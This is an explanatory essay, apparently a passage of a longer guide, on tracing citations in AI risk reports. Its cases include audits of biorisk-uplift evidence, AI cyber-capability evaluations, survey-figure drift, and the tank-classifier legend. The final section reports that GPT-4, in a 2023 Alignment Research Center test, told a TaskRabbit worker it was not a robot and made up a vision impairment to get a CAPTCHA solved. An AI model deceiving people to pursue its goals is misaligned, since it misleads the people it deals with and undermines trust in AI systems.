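The causes of quotation errors probably apply to AI safety reviews and risk reports too. Researchers surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues complained of authors who cite from the abstract, or even the title, or copy a reference from another paper. The survey found no significant difference between disciplines, though only 98 respondents worked in engineering, technology or applied science. Authors most often misjudged the sources they cited for background, and were more reliable when they cited a method they were using themselves. Most citations in an AI risk report describe other people's work, so the writers lack the safeguard of having to use what they cite.

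The medical rates are harder to apply to AI risk reports because most of the studies in the 2025 review covered original research articles, and few covered reviews or reports published outside journals. Two studies are more relevant because they covered documents written to inform official decisions. In one, which is included in the 2025 review, researchers checked 236 statements in ten UK policy documents on mental health. They found errors in 40% of the statements, and about half of the errors were major. The other study covered briefs that the American Psychological Association had sent to courts. According to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), a commentary on the study, 7% of citations in the briefs completely misrepresented the research and another 20% left out key qualifiers. Both studies suggest that errors are at least as common when experts write for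 officials as when they write for each other, but the samples are small and come from other subjects.

AI reports also rely more heavily than medical papers on preprints and web pages, which can change after being cited, so an auditor may read a different text from the one the writers used. The evidence goes out of date faster than in medicine, too. A sentence about what "current models" can't do may match its source exactly and still be false by the day of publication, so a low error rate wouldn't mean that the report was up to date.

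A larger writing team could raise or lower the error rate. With dozens of writers, someone is more likely to know the cited paper and notice a mistake. But more people also edit the text, and Baethge and Jergas mention revision as one cause of error, because an editor can rewrite a sentence and keep its old reference.

The medical error rate gives only a rough estimate of how many citations in an AI report are faulty. If each of the 1,451 references in the 2026 Safety Report supported one claim, a rate of 16.9% would mean about 245 faulty citations, 116 of them with major errors. But Baethge and Jergas also calculated a prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall. That would mean between about 70 and 670 faulty citations, before allowing for any difference between medicine and AI.

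Two large audits of AI research papers, *GhostCite* (2026) and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), don't narrow the range. Together they cover many thousands of references, but they check whether the cited works exist, not whether they support the claims.

*GhostCite* includes a survey in which 13 of 94 respondents agreed that it is acceptable to cite a paper on the basis of an AI summary without reading the original, and 17 were neutral. If people act on that view, new documents could have a different error rate from the old medical ones. Baethge and Jergas think that AI could both cause and catch quotation errors, and that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

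## What did the first audit of an AI policy paper find, and did it hold up?

In September 2023, 22 researchers posted a paper on whether AI developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. About five weeks later, a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, checked the paper's citations on biological risk in a post titled *Propaganda or Science*. The post seems to be the earliest citation-tracing audit of an AI policy paper, though nobody keeps a register of such audits and an older one may exist. 1a3orn's main finding, that the citations gave readers only an illusion of evidence, has held up well, but some of the post's other charges have not.

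The policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and many other institutions. It argues that some models likely to appear in the near future may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards or train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Its examples of possible harms include cyberattacks, propaganda and help with biological weapons. It recommends risk assessments before release, safer ways of sharing models, common standards, and government oversight when the stakes are high enough.

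### Eight sources in three groups

1a3orn did not check the paper's other citations because doing so would have taken too much unpaid time, but guessed in the post that they were of similar quality. The audit does not support that guess, because it covered one topic rather than a random sample of the paper's more than 200 references.

Before opening the sources, 1a3orn set two tests for the evidence:

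- Substitution: can a model give people information that they couldn't easily get from the internet or a textbook?
- Blockers: is missing information what stops people from making a biological weapon? If laboratory work and materials make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that supplies information can remove only the other 0.1%.

These tests are stricter than an ordinary codebook because 1a3orn asked whether each source supports not only the sentence that cites it but also the conclusion that sentence is meant to support. Much of the later argument came from the difference between those two questions.

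1a3orn sorted the sources into background material, documents from AI companies, and scientific papers.

| Group | Source | What Seger and colleagues cite it for | What 1a3orn found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Two papers on chemistry agents built on GPT-4 | Models can help to automate research | Experts had built much of the knowledge into the prompts and tools |
| Background | A statement from a Helena Biosecurity meeting | Concern that AI might soon pose extreme biological risks | Mostly about specialised tools, and mostly cites official documents |
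| Companies | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 | GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds | The compounds were already public online |
| Companies | An Anthropic blog post, and a Washington Post story on testimony to Congress | Tests of Claude 2 found significant potential for biosecurity risks | The company's conclusions, without its data |
| Science | An overview by Sandbrink | Models could make biological weapons easier for non-experts to get | No experiments, and no verdict on whether models beat search engines |
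| Science | A classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues | Models could reduce the expertise that dangerous research needs | No control group |

1a3orn doesn't discuss two other works cited in the same passages of the policy paper, a US Senate bill and a 2022 paper about designing toxins with drug-discovery software. Neither would have changed the result, since a bill isn't evidence of a risk and the toxin paper is about chemical weapons.

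### Where the chains ended

Anthropic's blog post was the best evidence of the eight. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone, that the effect was probably small at the time, and that the risk could become real in two to three years. It didn't publish how it had measured any of this, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet. The Washington Post story reports the same judgement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an auditor can't trace the claim any further.

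The classroom exercise was the only cited experiment on the main point. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave relevant answers. Readers of the policy paper needed to know whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. The exercise can't show this, because no group tried the same task with only a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates human studies of this kind, lists what is evidently the same exercise as giving no controlled estimate. Seger and colleagues cite the exercise twice, and Sandbrink and the Helena statement also cite it.

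The summary at the top of *Propaganda or Science* overstates the finding by saying that everything except Anthropic's statements rests on that one exercise. The body of the post doesn't show this. The chemistry papers and OpenAI's report describe tests of their own, and three of Sandbrink's four arguments don't depend on the students. 1a3orn is more accurate in the conclusion, which says that a surprising number of the citations lead back to the exercise. The UN panel made the same kind of mistake when it summarised its own report.

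While 1a3orn was writing, a team that included researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, released a second study. Participants used two versions of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, to work out how to obtain a pandemic virus. Again, nobody used only a search engine. The study came out after Seger and colleagues' paper, so they couldn't have cited it, but 1a3orn added it to check whether the field had better evidence.

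One of that study's authors replied in the comments and agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The co-author said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it, and also agreed that the study doesn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. This large concession applies to the second study, and the classroom exercise's authors didn't make it.

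### "Nobody said current models were dangerous"

Several commenters objected that 1a3orn had attacked a claim about existing models that the policy paper doesn't contain. They were mostly right. Seger and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim existing models are already too risky. Another footnote reports that Anthropic classified the models of the day as not yet adding significantly to the danger. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models.

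But the paper wasn't consistent about future models either. The first of those footnotes also disclaims any prediction about the next generation. Earlier, just after quoting Anthropic's forecast, the paper calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks. 1a3orn pointed out the mismatch and noted that the paper's recommendations are for things to do now.

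It would be unfair to demand experiments on models that don't exist yet, but a forecast can still rest on a trend, such as the results of controlled trials of one model after another. In 2023 there was no such trend to cite, only one company's unpublished tests and a general argument that models useful for biology will also be useful for harmful biology. The SecureBio co-author turned that argument into a good challenge, asking whether sceptics would bet that models will have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years. 1a3orn replied that models might speed up all laboratory work by the same amount, which could be good for the world overall. By then they were arguing about costs and benefits, which citations could not have settled.

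### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A commenter who works at SecureBio offered a different defence, that people in the field hold their views partly because of evidence they think would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to make a pandemic virus. The commenter admitted that this secrecy makes mistakes hard to catch, and that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach, and should pay trusted opponents to examine their reasoning. The commenter answered that democracies already pass security laws based on secrets, for example about nuclear weapons.

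This defence probably explains some of the gaps in the citation chain, but a claim traced to a private document should still be marked "not assessed", with a note of who holds the evidence.

The need for secrecy also justifies withholding less than the defence suggests. Instructions for making a virus are dangerous to publish, but the number of testers, the presence of a control group and the size of the difference are not. Researchers have since published all three for several trials without including a recipe, so Anthropic could probably have released more than it did in 2023. Even the companies lack some evidence, though. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a more recent Anthropic document that attributes the company's limited understanding of who might attack, and with what abilities, partly to restrictions on access to information.

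### Was the audit exaggerated?

The harshest description of the policy paper, "a groundless web of footnotes", came from a commenter. 1a3orn wrote that the paper "vastly misrepresents the state of the evidence". Another commenter thought both descriptions were too strong, and the table above mostly supports this view. The cited works exist, and most of them contain roughly what they are cited for, partly because Seger and colleagues hedge with words like "may", "could" and "nascent". One reader checked OpenAI's report and found that it did support the sentence about harmful compounds, but agreed with 1a3orn that it was poor evidence of any added danger.

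The sentence that matches its source least well is probably the one about Claude 2 and its "significant potential for biosecurity risks", since Anthropic was mainly worried about later models. A few pages earlier, though, the paper had quoted the company's view that the effects were "likely small today". Under the codebooks that medical researchers use, most of the eight would pass or count as minor errors. An auditor who checked each source only on its own would have given the paper a fairly good report. The paper's weakness is that its sources together show very little about models compared with the internet, which an auditor would see only by considering them as a whole.

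1a3orn's own citations had problems too. 1a3orn described the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, which is stronger than anything in the paper's recommendations. To justify choosing the paper, 1a3orn linked to comments by four policy specialists and presented them as having praised it. A commenter noticed that all four were among its authors. One of them then replied that the linked comments didn't praise the paper, but only expressed pleasure at having contributed and complimented the lead author. The paper's authors would probably have caught this quotation error if they had seen a draft of the post.

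The same co-author largely accepted the main criticism. In a forum comment, the co-author described the post as valid criticism of the quality of the biological literature cited and of how strongly the paper had put its case. The comment came from one of 22 authors and was not a formal response.

The charge about money is much weaker, because an audit of citations can't show why somebody paid for the work. 1a3orn noted that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in the citation chain, and suggested that it had either overlooked the missing controls or paid for science just good enough to cite. An employee of one funded organisation replied that the funder had almost never asked it for specific work. Other commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that played down AI's part in biological risk. 1a3orn agreed that an explanation involving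 less intent was reasonable.

### Was the claim true?

The citations didn't support the claim in 2023, but models might still have helped people more than the internet did. Researchers have since run the missing comparison between models and the internet several times.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two early trials that found no significant benefit from using language models: a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, apparently a RAND project that commenters on the audit had been waiting for, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. Trials with 2025 models found larger benefits. Anthropic reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology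 problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The laboratory results are different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of those with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a large help. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

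Exam scores had suggested a more dramatic result. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A policy writer who cited that test to prove that novices could now do the work would have repeated the 2023 mistake with better data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

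All of these trials used models that are now well behind the best, so they can't settle what a novice could do today. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest one, a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helps novices plan more than another company's model, Kimi K3, does. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether one more release adds to the danger, but the trial doesn't help much here because it didn't include the internet baseline that 1a3orn wanted and its result wasn't statistically significant.

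The verdict therefore depends on which version of the claim one tests:

| Version of the claim | Support cited in 2023 | What later trials suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation of models could enable extreme risks | Anthropic's forecast | No significant benefit in the 2024 trials, which were too small to rule out a modest one |
| Models will help substantially within two to three years | Anthropic's forecast | True for work at a computer, not shown for work in a laboratory |

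1a3orn was right that readers had no good way to check Anthropic's forecast, but the forecast has proved fairly accurate, at least for the part of the work done on a computer.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

When a citation fails, readers are left with what they had reason to believe without it. A minister who read *Propaganda or Science* in 2023 and concluded that models would never help anyone make a weapon would have gone as far beyond the evidence as one who read the policy paper and concluded that they soon would. The word "propaganda" in the post's title makes it easy to miss that 1a3orn didn't claim to have shown that the risk was unreal, and described Anthropic's statements as more than zero evidence.

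1a3orn called biological risk a strong supporting pillar of the paper but didn't check which recommendations depended on the failed citations about it. Most would hold up without them. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks before an irreversible release, and a lack of controlled evidence is a reason to do that. Their case for staged release and common standards also rests on cyberattacks and other misuse, whose references 1a3orn didn't check. The recommendation to keep some models closed applies only if a model's risks turn out to outweigh its benefits. 1a3orn complained that this condition makes the recommendation almost a tautology, but it also means the recommendation doesn't depend on the failed citations.

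The proposal for government enforcement is more exposed to weaknesses in the biological evidence, because the paper reserves enforcement for cases where the stakes are high enough, and mass death from a pandemic is the clearest example. The sentence about assuming that the next generation of models could be dangerous is weakened most. It sets the timetable for everything else, which makes it the closest to a key claim among the biological passages, and the main evidence given with it is Anthropic's forecast. A legislator deciding in 2023 whether to act that year or wait for a proper trial needed to know that the claim rested mainly on one company's forecast.

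## How can many citations rest on one piece of evidence?

Several of the references on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' policy paper led to the same classroom exercise, so counting the references would overstate the evidence. An auditor can find out how much evidence supports a claim by drawing its citation chains as a graph. Each document is a point, with an arrow to every document it cites for the claim. The arrows end at the root sources, if there are any.

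Only citations for the claim being traced get an arrow. A root source may have 60 references, but none of them gets an arrow because the claim is a result measured in that study.

### Twelve references, two experiments

In an invented example, a report has the claim "most people cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one", with 12 references. An auditor follows them all and draws up this table:

| Reference | What it cites for the claim | Where the chain ends |
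|---|---|---|
| 1. Conference paper | Nothing, has its own data | Experiment A |
| 2. Journal article by the same team | Nothing, has its own data | Experiment A |
| 3. Academic survey | 1 | Experiment A |
| 4. Academic survey | 2 | Experiment A |
| 5. Think-tank brief | 3 | Experiment A |
| 6. News story | 2 | Experiment A |
| 7. Government report | 5 | Experiment A |
| 8. Conference paper by another team | Nothing, has its own data | Experiment B |
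| 9. Blog post | 8 | Experiment B |
| 10. Consultancy report | 11 | Loop |
| 11. Trade magazine | 10 | Loop |
| 12. Popular book | Nothing, and has no data | Dead end |

Seven of the references rest on experiment A, two on experiment B, and three on no checkable evidence. References 1 and 2 look like separate studies, and only their methods sections show that both describe the same 80 volunteers. A graph built by a program from reference lists alone would have four end points (1, 2, 8 and 12) and would not show that they rest on only two experiments.

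You can find a loop in a short chain by listing each document as you open it and checking whether it is already on the list. In a bigger graph, you can cross out every document that cites nothing for the claim, along with the arrows pointing to it, repeating this for documents left with no outgoing arrows until there are none to remove. Any documents that remain are in a loop or lead into one. Here the first round removes 1, 2, 8 and 12, the second removes 3, 4, 6 and 9, the third removes 5, and the fourth removes 7. References 10 and 11 remain because they cite each other.

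To find dead ends, the auditor opens each document crossed out in the first round and checks it for data. Documents 1, 2 and 8 contain data, but document 12 doesn't, so it is a dead end.

A citation loop isn't always circular, because a source in it may have independent evidence. For example, UBS and Similarweb cited each other on ChatGPT's early audience, but Similarweb had its own data. The auditor therefore has to read the sources in any remaining loop before calling it circular.

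Citation loops mostly arise because people revise web pages and publish new editions of reports. They would be almost impossible if authors cited only finished, older work. It helps to record each edition as a separate source. For example, a consultancy's 2025 report might cite a 2024 magazine article that cites the consultancy's 2023 report, and the 2023 report might give no source for the claim. With the two reports recorded separately, the loop becomes a chain that ends at the 2023 report, and the auditor knows where the claim started.

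Two experiments may be plenty, if they are large and well run, but the graph can't show whether they are.

### A belief about muscle disease

The best-known study of this problem concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) set out to find every English-language paper in PubMed that made a statement on the subject. The search returned 766 papers, of which 242 discussed the protein or its precursors in this disease. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among those 242 papers and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the belief.

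Ten of the papers had relevant experimental data. Four supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

The four papers were also less independent than they looked, because all came from one laboratory and two probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the six neglected papers came from other laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

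Greenberg called the lopsided citing *citation bias*, which means systematically ignoring papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so the bias wasn't simply rivalry between laboratories. That laboratory's researchers never again cited the data in one of the two, though they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

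*Amplification* is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. The growth in paths is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a new paper that cites a well-connected review adds a path for every path that already leads from that review. Paths would multiply in much the same way around a true belief. The 94% and the dependence on four reviews are better evidence of a problem.

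*Invention* means creating a fact through citation. For example, 27 papers included the idea that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears. One early paper had suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes", but later authors cited it as stating definitely that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers with nothing on the timing. Greenberg calls these "dead end citations", but under the definitions used here they are quotation errors. Authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made unpublished methods and data look peer-reviewed.

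Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors acknowledged the critical findings whenever they made the claim. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities", a status Greenberg worked out from the pattern of links, much as a search engine ranks web pages. The belief had apparently owed its standing to what people chose to cite. Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle, so the belief could still have been true. The study covers only one belief, so it can't show how common such networks are. It also relies mostly on one person's reading of the papers, though a colleague checked 17% of them, including all those with primary data.

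An auditor who traced the references of a typical review in this network would have reached four real experiments and probably accepted the claim. Greenberg found the other six by searching the literature first. That takes so much work that it makes sense only for key claims. *Micropublications*, which builds on Greenberg's work, proposes spreading the effort by having authors cite a particular statement instead of a whole paper, in a format that lets software trace the statement to the data and methods.

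### The neural network that learned the weather

A famous cautionary tale in AI goes roughly like this. The US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does well on the training photos and on held-back photos, but fails on a new set. Somebody then notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days.

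Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than 20 versions of the story and found no report of the experiment. The versions disagree about nearly everything:

- The weather: the tanks are in the sun in some versions and under cloud in others.
- The date: it is anywhere from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War.
- The task: the network separates tanks from empty woods, American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts.
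- The giveaway: it can also be the angle of the shadows, or two rolls of film that somebody developed differently. The film comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

One person remembered hearing it in 1984 about pigeons.

People garble true stories too, so the contradictions don't prove much by themselves. The citations are more informative. Most tellers give no source, and those who do tend to cite a recent one, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the trail stops there. Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992, in an article written with Stuart Dreyfus and in a book. jefftk points out in *Detecting Tanks* that the article calls the story a "legend" and doesn't try to source it. The book uses nearly the same wording but omits "legend". In another chain, a 2000 book on data analysis cites a 1994 chemistry paper, which cites a television programme.

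The closest thing to a first-hand account is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. About 50 years earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. At the end, he stood up and objected that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone tested his objection.

Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, whose 1964 paper was on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. The paper doesn't describe a failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The researchers also processed their images in a way that should have removed differences in overall brightness. Gwern's theory is that people who retold Fredkin's objection turned it into a finding and then made up details to support it.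 This would be an example of what Greenberg calls "invention", spread mostly by word of mouth.

Gwern concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". The page's subtitle, "probably never happened", is more cautious and fits the evidence better. Classified reports could hide a failure as easily as a success, and Kanal was describing his own project. An auditor would record that the citations lead to no documented experiment.

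The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". *Report 422*, filed under that incident, is Gwern's essay debunking the story. Anyone who counted reports as evidence that incidents happened would count this essay as support for the story. Greenberg avoided this mistake by marking whether each citation supported or criticised the claim.

Teachers can make the point without the tank story, because documented cases exist. Gwern mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. But even real cases need checking. A 2017 article's example of faulty learning was a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. According to the original paper, the researchers had trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

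### The UN panel's box on Claude Mythos

Some claims have only one or two root sources because hardly anyone could collect evidence. A box on pages 35 and 36 of the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* discusses the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of the most advanced models. Most of it is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations. In his flyingpenguin post, Davi Ottenheimer traces the box to references 16, 17 and 72 and calls them "an entirely closed circle" of self-interested documents.

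That list is slightly wrong. The references that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites in the box are 17, 72 and 229:

- Reference 17 is Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. The panel cites it for the launch of that effort.
- Reference 72 is a blog post by Mozilla, a partner in the project. The panel cites it for the number of security bugs fixed in the Firefox browser, which rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. (The box calls this a 1,000% surge, but those figures make it at least 1,300%.)
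- Reference 229 is the International AI Safety Report's first Key Update, which is older than Mythos. The panel cites it for risks that include biological weapons.

Reference 16, cited on page 12 for a different point, is Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Adding it to the box would have given readers more detail, but not a second, independent set of tests.

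The bigger problem is that four of the box's five examples have no reference. They are a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, a set of attacks on the Linux kernel, and a score of 83.1% on a benchmark called CyberGym. The first probably comes from reference 17, an Anthropic announcement that reports the same flaw and describes OpenBSD's reputation for security in similar terms. That flaw is the first of three examples in the announcement, and the FFmpeg and Linux examples may well be the other two.

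Ottenheimer is right that everything cited about Mythos comes from the developer or a partner, but the citations do not form a "circle". Anthropic ran its own tests and Mozilla fixed its own bugs, so both documents report primary evidence. They are root sources with a stake in the result, and the panel could have marked that stake, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk. Mozilla's evidence also differs from Anthropic's because Mozilla counted repairs to its own product, and a browser maker has less reason than an AI company to exaggerate how many security holes an AI found in its browser.

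### Was there anything else to cite?

The panel had no large literature to choose from, because most researchers had no access to the model. But the UK's AI Security Institute did have early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and published its own results within about a week of the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for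 the next best model.

The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model could set off alarms without penalty, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

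Both sets of results were public about seven weeks before the UN report came out. The panel was still adding sources then, including Mozilla's post, and its members probably knew of the institute's work. On page 15 they cite a 2026 paper on "multi-step cyber attack scenarios" (reference 29), which appears to describe the company-network simulation. On the same page they warn that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The institute's results would have been an obvious choice for the box.

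However, they would have supported only part of it. The institute didn't test whether Mythos had found the particular flaws in OpenBSD or FFmpeg, so a citation to its results wouldn't have supported those examples. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the institute's analysis backs up Anthropic's claims about how good Mythos is at finding security flaws (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*), which is fair as a general statement.

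Ottenheimer goes further and calls the OpenBSD example "False. Disproven," arguing that one of the eight freely downloadable models AISLE tried recovered the whole OpenBSD attack cheaply. If so, the flaw is real, and the dispute is over whether finding it took a model as advanced as Mythos. The answer depends heavily on how much help the other models had. The flaw was public by then, and finding a bug is much easier when somebody has shown you the right code than when you have to search an entire operating system.

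The box was thinly sourced, but its main claim, that Mythos was unusually capable at attacking computer systems, was probably right. Its weakest claim is that the model discovered the flaws "autonomously". The institute's tests make this plausible, but for the flaws in the box, readers must rely mainly on Anthropic's word. It is easier to check that the flaws existed. Anthropic gave technical details only of flaws that developers had already patched, so OpenBSD's maintainers should have their own record of the repair, which the panel could have cited.

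## How do numbers and conclusions change as they are repeated?

A citation chain can end at a sound root source and still deliver a wrong claim, because writers along the way reword what they read. Six things commonly change or disappear:

- The figure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluator METR, estimated that the length of software task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original result as four months, which is closer to METR's later estimates.
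- The unit. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the doubling in task length became AI "getting twice as good".
- The population. METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, and a Swedish news site turned the result into one about new AI models in general.
- The date. The 2026 Safety Report's estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic appears to go back to a count by the company Deeptrace in 2019. Without the year, readers will take it for a description of the internet today.
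- A condition. Many people who repeat METR's task lengths leave out that the AI is expected to fail half the time at that length.
- A hedge. The UN panel dropped "estimated" from ChatGPT's first 100 million users.

Applying a figure to a wider population than the source did can count as either number drift or scope drift, so a codebook should state which label to use. Dropped conditions and hedges are harder to catch than changed figures, because a checker who searches the source for the number will find it there unchanged.

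### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, a small research group called AI Impacts invited about 4,300 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, to take a survey. Of those invited, 738 (17%) answered at least part of it.

The survey became famous for the claim, roughly, that "half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all". AI Impacts had asked about extinction in more than one way, and gave different questions to different random groups. It repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%.

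| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 2022 respondents | 2022 median | 2023 respondents | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | | 655 | 5% |

The 10% is the median answer to the question about losing control, so at least 81 of the 162 people answered 10% or higher.

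In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that AI Impacts had surveyed more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from "future A.I. systems". The 700 counts everyone in the survey and the 10% comes from the question about control of AI, but the cause they gave is closer to the one in the general question, whose median was 5%. The people surveyed were conference authors, who did not necessarily work for a leading company. Harris and Raskin's talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, from the same month, kept the part about control but dropped "disempowerment", so the whole 10% was for extinction and no longer covered a world in which everybody is alive but machines are permanently in charge.

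Some critics correctly replied that the line was based on 81 people, but this is a weak objection. The 162 were a random group of the respondents, so the sampling error on a result of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. The low response rate is a bigger worry, because five in six of the people invited didn't answer and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The popular line also has some support from a third question, put to a much larger group, about how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was again 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%. A careful writer in 2023 could therefore have written that about half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. In the later survey, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending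 on the question, so "half" is near the top of the range.

The median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or that a more specific story seems more probable. The same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many respondents, which makes noise a less likely explanation. If the wording can double the median, a writer who merges the two questions leaves out a detail that readers need to interpret the figure.

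### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI published a system card, a kind of safety report, with GPT-4 in March 2023. The card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the solution.

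Most of the system card's account is about what the model wrote. The evaluators' own account, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through in a 2023 post, has more about what people did:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and described the available tools | Researchers |
| Suggested using TaskRabbit | Apparently a researcher |
| Operated the website and passed on the messages | A researcher |
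| Wrote the request to the worker | GPT-4 |
| Told the model to reason out loud | Researchers |
| Reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and made up the excuse | GPT-4 |
| Solved the CAPTCHA | The worker |

Vice's headline that week was that GPT-4 had "hired" an unwitting worker by pretending to be a vision-impaired human. Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) describes GPT-4 accessing TaskRabbit and contacting the worker itself, with no researcher at the keyboard. Both versions are right about the lie. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anybody told GPT-4 to deceive the worker, and its written reasoning shows that it came up with the excuse to pursue its goal.

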